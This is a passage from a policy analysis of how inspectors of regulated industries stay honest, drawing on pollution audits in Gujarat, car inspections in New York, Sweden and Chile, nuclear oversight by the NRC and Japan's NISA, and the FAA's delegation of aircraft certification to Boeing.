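The experiment measured only the combined effect of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the researchers had too few plants to test each part alone.

There is some suggestive evidence on two of the parts. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started in the second. The timing was not random, so something else could have caused the jump, but the pay is the obvious explanation. The evidence on backchecks is weaker. Auditors whose clients had recently been backchecked became more accurate at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those too. There is no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment.

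Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment, higher fees and backchecks depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can pocket the difference. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with some checking. If auditors are assigned but paid too little, they have no money for sampling. These arguments are sensible, but they are not measurements. A legislature that adopted assignment without backchecks, or backchecks without assignment, could not expect the fall from 29 percent to 5.

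The result is also evidence about the honesty threshold from the theory of certifiers. In the first year, 42 audit firms filed about 340 reports on these plants, or roughly eight each. Even if losing those clients were the only penalty, a one-in-eight chance of exposure should have been enough to keep the firms honest. Auditors hired by the plants evidently thought the chance was much lower. Having several clients gave them little reason to be honest when nobody checked their work.

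The experiment compared two ways of using private auditors, so it provides little evidence on whether government inspectors would have done better. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the people doing the backchecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Car inspections

Many governments license private garages to test cars for safety and emissions. Drivers can usually pick the garage, and most care more about passing than about an accurate result.

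*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. The study compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. This effect is small, but it means each rival led stations to pass a little over one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival's effect was about three times the average.

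Stations had a reason to please drivers, because those who failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a loyal customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Stations that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition increased leniency mainly for cars built before 2001, whose rules made it easier for a mechanic to erase stored fault codes just before the test and still get a pass. New stations, which were struggling to stay in business, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

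Because stations choose where to open, Bennett and colleagues do not claim that competition definitely caused the leniency, but their comparisons make other explanations less plausible. New York was also policing the stations. In 2010 it audited every station at least once, openly or undercover, revoked 66 licenses, and suspended 109.

Sweden tried to prevent conflicts of interest when it ended a state-owned company's monopoly on car inspections in July 2010. It let private firms in and allowed them to set their own prices, but barred inspection stations from selling repairs, parts or gasoline. The regulator visits stations and analyzes their results. *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte 2018) includes a study, written with Håkan Holm, of 22.5 million inspections between 2010 and 2015. The study compared each station's pass rates as local competition changed. It also used a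 statistical method meant to account for factors that might both attract new stations to an area and affect its pass rates. Both approaches showed higher pass rates where competition was stronger. So stations can be lenient even when they don't sell repairs, and the fee for next year's inspection may be enough of an incentive.

Habte and Holm had no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks, so they couldn't tell from pass rates which cars should have failed. Habte also found that competition had benefits: stations opened for longer, including at weekends, and the average car owner valued having a station closer to home at around 100 kronor.

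The evidence from Chile is the most relevant to a small industry because many local inspection markets there had only one private certifier, and the government decided when to add another. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. In 13 markets, the transport ministry held tenders to bring in more suppliers. After a rival entered, the chance that a car passed its full inspection at an existing station rose by almost 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, roughly halving the share of cars that failed on emissions.

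Adding a second certifier had the largest effect, and adding more had little further effect. This would explain why the effects in New York look so small, since most drivers there already had many stations to choose from. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competing stations, and found almost no effect, although other evidence shows that stations there do misreport.

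In the model, two certifiers will either both be honest or both be lenient. Both should prefer honesty, because they split the same drivers either way and lenient stations risk losing their concessions. But each also gains by being slightly more lenient than the other, and in practice both became lenient.

Some of the Chilean results are hard to interpret. Pass rates began rising at least two quarters before the rival opened. This often suggests that something else was changing, although firms knew of the entry about a year ahead and may have started building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent where a rival entered, but the ministry mostly added suppliers where the number of vehicles was growing, which also increases pollution. Road accidents did not increase measurably.

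Inspections took 26 percent less time on average after a rival arrived. The drop could reflect better service or less careful checking, and the data can't show which. Other measures of service, such as cleanliness and signage, did not improve.

Barahona and colleagues conclude that each market should have a single private operator, chosen by tender, as happens in Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Where that is politically impossible, they would assign drivers to stations and charge those who switch, or let drivers trade the right to use a particular location.

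None of these studies was designed to compare private certifiers with government inspectors. Barahona and colleagues cite a 1998 California study in which state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private stations did. Unless the officials were testing worse cars, this is evidence for government inspection, but Chile's private monopolies suggest that much of the difference may come from competition rather than from who employs the inspector.

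### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2014) used data from nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers around the world to study what makes these auditors strict. They found that experienced and highly trained auditors were stricter, and so were teams that included women. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when they had audited the same factory before.

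Auditors were not randomly assigned to these factories, and nobody rechecked their findings. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay. A factory may also have fewer violations at an auditor's second visit because it fixed what the first one found. These results are therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat results on whether payment causes leniency. They do add some evidence about expertise, which the other studies barely address and which an untrained team would still lack if someone else paid for the audit.

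Despite the finding about repeat visits, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex industries, where auditors need time to learn a client's books. One compromise would be to keep the same certifier for several years but change some of its team members.

### What carries over to five to ten firms

In pollution audits, car inspections and factory audits, certifiers were more lenient when the client could switch certifiers or was paying for the inspection. In Gujarat, a package of reforms that included assigning auditors to firms reduced leniency. All this evidence comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of sites. The car studies varied the number of certifiers, but no study varied the number of firms to be inspected.

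A New York station carried out about 600 tests a year, so one driver accounted for less than 0.2 percent of its tests. Stations bent the rules even for customers who each brought in so little business, which suggests that certifiers with a few large clients would be at least as tempted. But a scandal at a large client may also hurt a certifier more, as Reynolds and Francis argued, and the studies can't show which effect is larger.

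Not letting firms choose or pay their own certifiers should still help, since that remedy doesn't depend on the number of firms. Chile's experience suggests that letting firms choose between two certifiers may be enough to produce leniency, and that a regulator should not count on a second certifier to keep the first one honest.

Random assignment will probably be much less effective when only two certifiers are competent. In Gujarat, 18 audit firms took part in the new system in its first year, so a plant could hardly predict which one it would get and had little chance to cultivate its auditor in advance. With only two certifiers, a regulated firm can build good relations with both. If the law also limited how long a certifier could stay with one firm, as Gujarat's rules did, the two would take turns and the assignment would be entirely predictable. The firm would still be unable to fire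 its certifier, which is probably the more important benefit of random assignment.

It is also harder to keep certifiers financially independent of the firms they inspect when an industry is small. Gujarat's auditors could be honest at their assigned plants while relying on other plants for the rest of their income. In an industry of six firms, a certifier's consulting or testing customers would often be the same firms it inspects. Banning certifiers from other business would remove this conflict of interest but make it harder for a small certifier to stay in business.

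The threat of dismissal also weakens when there are few auditors. A regulator with 42 auditors can decertify one with little disruption, but a regulator with two would leave the other as a monopolist, possibly without enough staff to do all the work. Barahona and colleagues doubt that any punishment harsher than revoking a concession would be credible in Chile, and with two certifiers even revocation would be hard to carry out.

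With six inspections a year, a one-in-five rule would produce only one or two backchecks, too few to tell a careless certifier from an unlucky one. But the regulator could easily recheck all six, or repeat a random fifth of the individual tests within each inspection. Gujarat set auditors' pay by ranking them on accuracy, which makes no sense with only two auditors. The regulator could instead pay each one according to a fixed standard of accuracy.

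Defining accuracy may be the bigger obstacle. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and by the same standard procedures, so a large gap in the readings usually meant that someone had cheated. Where people are still inventing the tests, two honest teams can disagree. Paying a certifier to match the backcheck might also encourage it to run only the tests it expects the other team to repeat, when the regulator most needs it to look for problems nobody has thought of. Competition between certifiers may also do more harm when tests are unsettled. In New York, it did the most harm among older cars, whose test results were easiest to manipulate, and an unsettled test leaves a certifier more room for manipulation.

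In Gujarat, a separate group of colleges did the rechecking. They were qualified to measure pollution and never audited these plants themselves. If only two bodies in the country can examine a technology, they would have to recheck each other, which gives each a reason to be lenient. The regulator can avoid this by doing the rechecking itself, though it may have to hire experts away from the two certifiers.

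## Government inspectors at nuclear plants

The studies of private inspectors don't show how well government inspectors do when an industry has few firms. American nuclear power provides a long record on this question, though not an experiment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspected a fairly small group of companies since 1975, and no American power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. But its inspectors missed a hole in the lid of a reactor, and in Japan a government inspectorate with even fewer companies to watch did not prevent the Fukushima disaster.

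### How the inspections work

The NRC relies heavily on resident inspectors, government employees who work full-time at one plant. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried the idea in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Twenty inspectors took up posts in 1978, and after Three Mile Island the program expanded to every operating site by 1981. Some proposals to station government staff inside AI companies are modeled on this program.

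Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can also bring them safety complaints. The NRC generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Specialists from regional offices inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

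The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant so that they don't grow too close to it. It also discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff and spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector has to learn the plant from scratch. In a 1997 NRC paper on this trade-off, staff reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more had left the program in each of the previous four years.

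Every plant gets the same baseline inspection program, a list of procedures that specify what inspectors sample and how often. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives the program's size as about 2,165 hours per site a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the latest cuts.

An inspector who finds a fault first decides whether it is more than minor. The plant has to fix minor faults too, but the NRC doesn't write them up as findings. More serious faults get a color for their safety significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. According to POWER Magazine, anything above Green leads to extra inspections. Plants also report performance statistics every quarter, which the NRC color-codes and posts online.

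The colors together determine how much scrutiny a reactor gets. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Reactors in the second category get only slightly more inspection. In the first half of 2026, they averaged 676 hours of direct inspection, compared with 637 for those in the top category, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

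Nearly all findings are Green, including 293 of the 299 in 2025. The other six were White. The number of Green findings is a poor measure of safety because it depends on where inspectors draw the line between minor and more than minor. The number used to differ widely among the four regions, with the gap peaking in 2013, and it fell after the NRC trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently.

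### What it costs per site, reactor and company

The count rose to 95 reactors at 55 sites when the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status in August 2025. Averages per site, per reactor and per parent company differ widely.

| | Per site (55) | Per reactor (95) | Per parent company (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors (about 150 in 2022) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Inspection-related staff hours in 2025 (279,469) | 5,081 | 2,940 | 13,300 |
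| Budget for operating reactors in fiscal 2026 ($682 million) | $12.4 million | $7.2 million | $32 million |

The figure for inspectors per site is somewhat too high, because the 150 inspectors include some at fuel plants and construction sites. Judging by the 2025 data, the NRC's figure of 5,960 hours per reactor for fiscal 2024 appears to be per site. If so, the work came to about 320,000 hours that year, not 560,000.

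Under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover $818.9 million of its $971.5 million budget from the firms it regulates. Companies pay $5.55 million a year for each operating reactor, whatever the inspectors find, plus hourly fees for inspections and license reviews. Congress sets the agency's budget, so no company can cut its bill by complaining about an inspector, although the industry can lobby Congress for a smaller agency.

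Fixed costs per reactor also rise as the industry shrinks. If 20 of the 95 reactors closed and total annual fees stayed the same, each remaining reactor's fee would rise to about $7 million.

Inspection is a small part of the cost of regulating reactors. At the 2026 rate of $337 an hour, which includes overheads, the inspection hours worked in 2025 would cost about $94 million, or roughly $1 million per reactor. The total is about a seventh of the budget for operating reactors, which also covers licensing and research. Handing the site visits to private certifiers would therefore save little unless the government also gave up much of the expertise that supports them.

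### Why the companies also inspect each other

In 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. It has no legal powers and no agency formally supervises it, so it is not quite a self-regulatory organization (SRO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

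*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, explains why companies put up with this. An accident at one plant can turn the public and the government against all of them, so the worst-run plant in the country puts every company at risk. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own $500 million of liability insurance. A company with five reactors could owe about $790 million for an accident at someone else's plant.

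Nuclear companies can police one another more easily because there are few of them. Olson's argument that small groups organize more easily applies to this as well as to lobbying, since each company bears a noticeable share of the cost of a bad accident. The chief executives can also all meet in one room, and Rees describes annual meetings where they learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. Most of them ran local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas companies competing for the same customers would have more reason to keep it secret.

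INPO's grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the companies own, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Because members share the losses, each wants the others' grades to be accurate.

INPO sends its evaluations to the plant's owner and does not publish them. The argument for secrecy is that employees speak more freely and that companies would fight a public grade much harder. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep confidential the reports INPO gave it voluntarily, reasoning that INPO might otherwise stop providing them. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's grades predict anything. American plants have become safer since 1979, but the NRC was inspecting them the whole time, so it is hard to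 tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

Rees's own evidence suggests that INPO needs the NRC. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then pressed the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer review worked much better once the company had seen that the NRC could close the plant.

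### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems.

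The corrosion had been developing for years at a plant that had resident inspectors and that the NRC considered a good performer. The agency's Inspector General found that NRC staff had access in 2000 to a plant report with a photograph of rust-colored deposits on the lid, but nobody followed it up. INPO's evaluators also visited regularly and missed the problem.

The NRC had another chance in 2001. Other plants had reported cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, so the agency asked the plants most at risk to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The Inspector General concluded that they did so in large part to spare the company money. He also found that the NRC had in effect demanded proof of danger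 before it would act, although the law required the company to give reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

FirstEnergy could not fire the NRC, and the agency's leniency can be explained without assuming that its staff hoped for jobs at the company. The agency was lenient because closing a plant would impose a large and certain cost on one company to prevent an uncertain danger. In an industry with few plants, every such decision is a major event, which may make inspectors more reluctant to act on partial evidence. FirstEnergy also controlled much of what the NRC knew. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for giving the agency misleading information about the inspections.

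### Japan before Fukushima

Japan had ten companies running 54 reactors when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the companies and, like the NRC, stationed inspectors at the plants. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the companies had captured their regulators.

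The commission found that by 2006 both NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity, which it needed for cooling. The company did not prepare for this, and NISA did not require it to. In the 1990s, Japanese regulators had asked power companies to help write the justification for not requiring protection against a long power failure.

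NRC resident inspectors who leave a plant usually keep working for the same safety agency. In Japan, by contrast, NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and its officials moved every few years between safety work and other jobs in the ministry. They had little time to become experts, and their careers depended on an employer that promoted nuclear power. The commission thought NISA's staff lacked the expertise to stand up to the companies.

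The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan did the same only in 2012, with a new authority whose staff face limits on returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Separation does not guarantee safety, though, since the Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the American reform.

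The third difference is transparency. The NRC publishes inspection reports and plant ratings, so journalists, politicians and local residents can ask why a plant has a White finding. Japanese regulators settled many questions with the companies informally, so outsiders had much less to check.

These differences probably explain part of Japan's failure, but the two countries also differ in many other ways, including their earthquakes and courts. The comparison still suggests that inspectors' career paths matter more than whether they are stationed at the plant, because Japan had resident inspectors too.

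### Inspections after the 2025 order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC that, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, told the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The NRC still isn't part of an energy ministry, but the order moves it closer to the mixed role NISA had. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without alleging misconduct. Fixed terms were supposed to protect commissioners from being removed for their opinions, so the firing gave the others a reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

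The order also required the NRC to revise its reactor inspections to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." Congress had already asked for more efficient oversight in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024. In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples instead of the average. In March 2026 the commissioners approved further cuts, which took effect in July. Together with changes to security inspections, the cuts reduce baseline hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). At a typical site, that would lower the total from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

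The two resident inspectors will stay and take over some of the specialists' work. Inspectors will do more of their work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. Because the threshold for "more than minor" will be higher, the NRC will document fewer findings of very low significance.

The NRC argues that plants have become much safer while inspection hours have barely changed. Its staff calculated that incidents that raised the risk of an accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. Inspectors have issued an average of about 70 percent fewer findings above Green each year since 2015 than before, though looser security thresholds account for some of that drop. These are better measures than the number of Green findings because they depend less on an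 inspector's judgment.

The staff conceded that they could not work out from the trends exactly how many hours of inspection effective oversight requires. If inspections helped make the plants safer, cutting them could undo some of the improvement. The commissioners told the staff to make sure that the new program would catch any decline in safety as early as possible.

The case for following up on small problems draws on the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), an NRC official described how three White findings there prompted a closer look that uncovered major problems. Pilgrim then spent more than three years under heavy scrutiny, though it never received a Yellow or Red finding, the more serious grades. The official was objecting to changes under discussion in 2019, but the argument also applies to the new changes. One employee filed a formal objection to the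 higher threshold, but the NRC kept both the objection and its answer secret.

Some of the cuts match earlier requests from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which had urged the NRC to reduce baseline inspection hours and stop issuing press releases about White findings, according to POWER Magazine. That doesn't prove the industry captured the NRC, because the industry may have been right. But outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it was as the NRC publishes fewer findings. The number of findings had already fallen from about 490 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, before the new threshold applied. Plants can't have improved that much in a year, so much of the drop must have come from fewer samples, the long government shutdown in the fall and changes in what inspectors wrote up.

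### Staff and speed

The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements, according to GAO. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 people had left in 16 months, many of them senior executives or specialists, while 59 had joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The agency expected to use about 2,450 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, though its budget allowed for 2,802.

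The ADVANCE Act let the NRC hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither power and had only given 18 employees performance bonuses totaling $335,000. An in-house inspectorate can lose its expertise even when the law allows it to compete for staff and the industry pays its costs. Replacing the people who leave is slow because new inspectors must complete long training and pass an oral board before they can work alone.

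To speed up licensing, the order calls for final decisions on applications within 12 or 18 months, depending on the type, and for caps on what the NRC can charge for a review. Once a review reaches its cap, further work brings in no service fees, so the agency has a financial reason to finish. According to the NRC's chief data officer, new technology is also shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

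Between April and June 2026, the NRC finished about 94 percent of its reviews of changes to reactor licenses on schedule. But open requests to change the licenses of operating reactors rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 at the end of June 2026. Companies submitted 358 requests in those nine months, and the NRC completed 244. The government shutdown explains part of the gap, but even between April and June, when the government was open, companies submitted 113 requests and the NRC completed only 79. If requests keep arriving faster than the staff can review them, waits will soon grow even if the NRC keeps meeting its deadlines.

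The same staff are rewriting the rules. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings under way, covering 47 regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that one proposal, on reactor licensing, runs to 553 pages. Murray and Kaptur, both Democrats, said they supported efficiency but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of the changes on safety. They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for the rewriting, and what decline in safety would lead it to restore a requirement it had dropped.

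## Delegated inspection at aircraft manufacturers

The NRC sends its own employees into nuclear plants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also has inspectors, but it lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking of new aircraft on its behalf. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to a figure quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing matters far more than the other three because it is the only American maker of large airliners.

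### How the FAA approves a design and an airplane

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building it. The last step before delivery is an airworthiness certificate for each airplane, which confirms that it is safe to fly. A company that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then looks mainly at the changes and the parts they affect.

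The company has to show through tests or analysis that the design complies with each safety rule. Someone then has to make a finding that the evidence is good enough. The FAA keeps some findings for its own engineers and delegates others. In principle, it keeps anything new or critical to safety and delegates what engineers already understand well.

Delegation in aviation is more than 50 years old. The FAA used to appoint many individual engineers at manufacturers to act on its behalf. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, which lets a company run a unit of employees with delegated powers. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) also widened the range of tasks that could be delegated and the kinds of organization that could qualify. Federal rules require the unit's staff to have the expertise for the findings they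 make (eCFR), but the FAA lost much of its influence over who was chosen. About 80 organizations held an ODA in 2019, including repair stations and parts makers.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when investigators counted them in 2019 and 2020. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 or 45 employees, depending on the count. The larger count included 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Each FAA engineer therefore had more than 60 Boeing employees to oversee, and also had to make the findings that the agency had not delegated.

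### One dominant manufacturer

An inspectorate that oversees several similar firms can move its specialists between them and notice when one firm's safety analysis is weaker than the others'. The FAA can't do this with large airliners because Boeing is the only American manufacturer and European regulators do most of the work of certifying Airbus. An engineer who wants to understand the newest flight controls also has an obvious reason to work at Boeing instead of the FAA.

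Boeing also knows much more about its factories than the FAA does. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the agency handled nearly 1,100 cases in which Boeing had broken production rules, and Boeing itself reported about 63 percent of them. Companies that report their own violations promptly can avoid fines. Self-reporting gives the FAA information that its inspectors would otherwise miss, but it also means that the agency relies on the company for most of what it knows.

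The FAA can ground Boeing's airplanes or stop its production, but airlines and thousands of suppliers would bear much of the cost, and Airbus could not fill the gap for years. Fines are easier to impose, but they have been tiny relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over the years when most of the violations occurred exceeded $80 billion, so even the full $36 million would be less than 0.05 percent of them.

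### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the airplane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both airplanes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

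In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed the final approval back to Boeing.

When the FAA made that decision, its key certification engineers did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS during testing in 2016, although FAA flight-test staff did. Boeing had extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, with a result that the pilot considered catastrophic. No rule required Boeing to report this to the FAA. The agency's engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion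 Air crash, when some of them first learned how the whole system worked.

Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, and the FAA would have paid more attention to it if Boeing had. This is a serious weakness wherever an agency delegates low-risk work and keeps the rest, because the agency judges risk partly from the company's own analysis. A company that underestimates a hazard therefore also makes an outside check less likely.

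Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had captured it. An international panel of aviation authorities, convened by the FAA, found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also doubted that the Boeing office had enough engineers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the process was inadequate.

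A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favorable. Experts it interviewed agreed that certifying the MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the airplane told senators that this claim was "utterly incorrect" because the amended certificate let Boeing avoid newer requirements for warning pilots.

More government review might not have caught the problem with MCAS. Boeing's 787 had battery fires in 2013, and accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a fire. FAA staff had reviewed that assessment and missed the gap. A government review of MCAS would also have relied on documents from Boeing, which admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. But the FAA's engineers understood MCAS once they examined it closely,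 so an earlier review with full information would have had a reasonable chance of catching the problem.

The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to blame on delegation. In December 2018, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. NRC staff had made a similar choice when they let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running.

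### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and it requires the FAA to review the assumptions behind critical design features before delegating findings about them. It also restored some of the agency's control over who joins an ODA unit. Companies are banned from interfering with unit members' work and face larger fines if they do.

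The FAA was slow to enforce the ban on interference. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations of pressure that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets, then closed it without the bolts that hold it in place.

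The FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so government employees cleared this airplane to fly before Boeing delivered it in October 2023. Delegation therefore did not cause the failure of the final inspection. Interior panels would have hidden the missing bolts by then. An inspector who sees only the finished product can miss a mistake that was obvious on the factory floor a few weeks earlier.

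The FAA also had inspectors in Boeing's factories. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, they carried out more than 300 audits of the 737 and 787 factories and their suppliers, when the rules required only 54. But final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes. At about 100 audits a year, checking each process once would have taken more than 13 years, even if every audit had covered five. Inspectors chose what to audit partly from their own experience, usually worked the weekday first shift, and kept no full record of which processes they had already checked. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 violations involving inspection and testing, and treated all but three as isolated.

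The final inspections did produce useful data. From December 2020 to July 2023, the average number of problems FAA inspectors found on a finished 737 rose by nearly three. In August 2023, FAA officials nevertheless asked to let Boeing issue the certificates again. The official who drafted the request had seen steady improvement in quality. The managers who backed it didn't know that colleagues were investigating complaints of pressure on the Boeing employees who would issue the certificates. After the door plug accident, the request went no further.

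### Returning the certificates to Boeing

After the accident, the FAA barred Boeing from making more than 38 of its 737 MAX jets a month. This suggests that a regulator can threaten even a dominant company once the public is alarmed. But the cap had little effect on Boeing at first, because production problems and a strike kept its output below 38 for more than a year.

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years after seeing improvements in "most areas" it had monitored, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). On September 29, Boeing resumed issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, alternating weeks with the FAA, which had taken over the 787 certificates in 2022.

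In July 2026 the FAA announced that eight months of data had shown comparable findings in the weeks when Boeing certified its own jets and the weeks when the FAA did. It fully restored Boeing's power to certify its jets as airworthy on July 20. By then it had also raised Boeing's production cap to 47 jets a month, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026).

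Alternating weeks was a much better test than the FAA had planned in 2023, when it could not show the inspector general any written criteria for letting Boeing issue certificates again. It was still weaker than Gujarat's backchecks, because FAA and Boeing inspectors examined different airplanes and Boeing's employees knew the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings during the trial don't establish how strict Boeing's inspectors will be now that it has ended. The FAA could find out by reinspecting a random sample of the airplanes Boeing has cleared.

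The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. The door plug failure supports that argument, since government control of the last inspection did not prevent it. But the benefit depends on the agency choosing its factory audits better than it did before 2024. On November 2, 2026, it ordered inspections of 787s because Boeing lacked records of some production checks, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Later that month, the inspector general announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026).

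### Can Boeing's employees be independent of Boeing?

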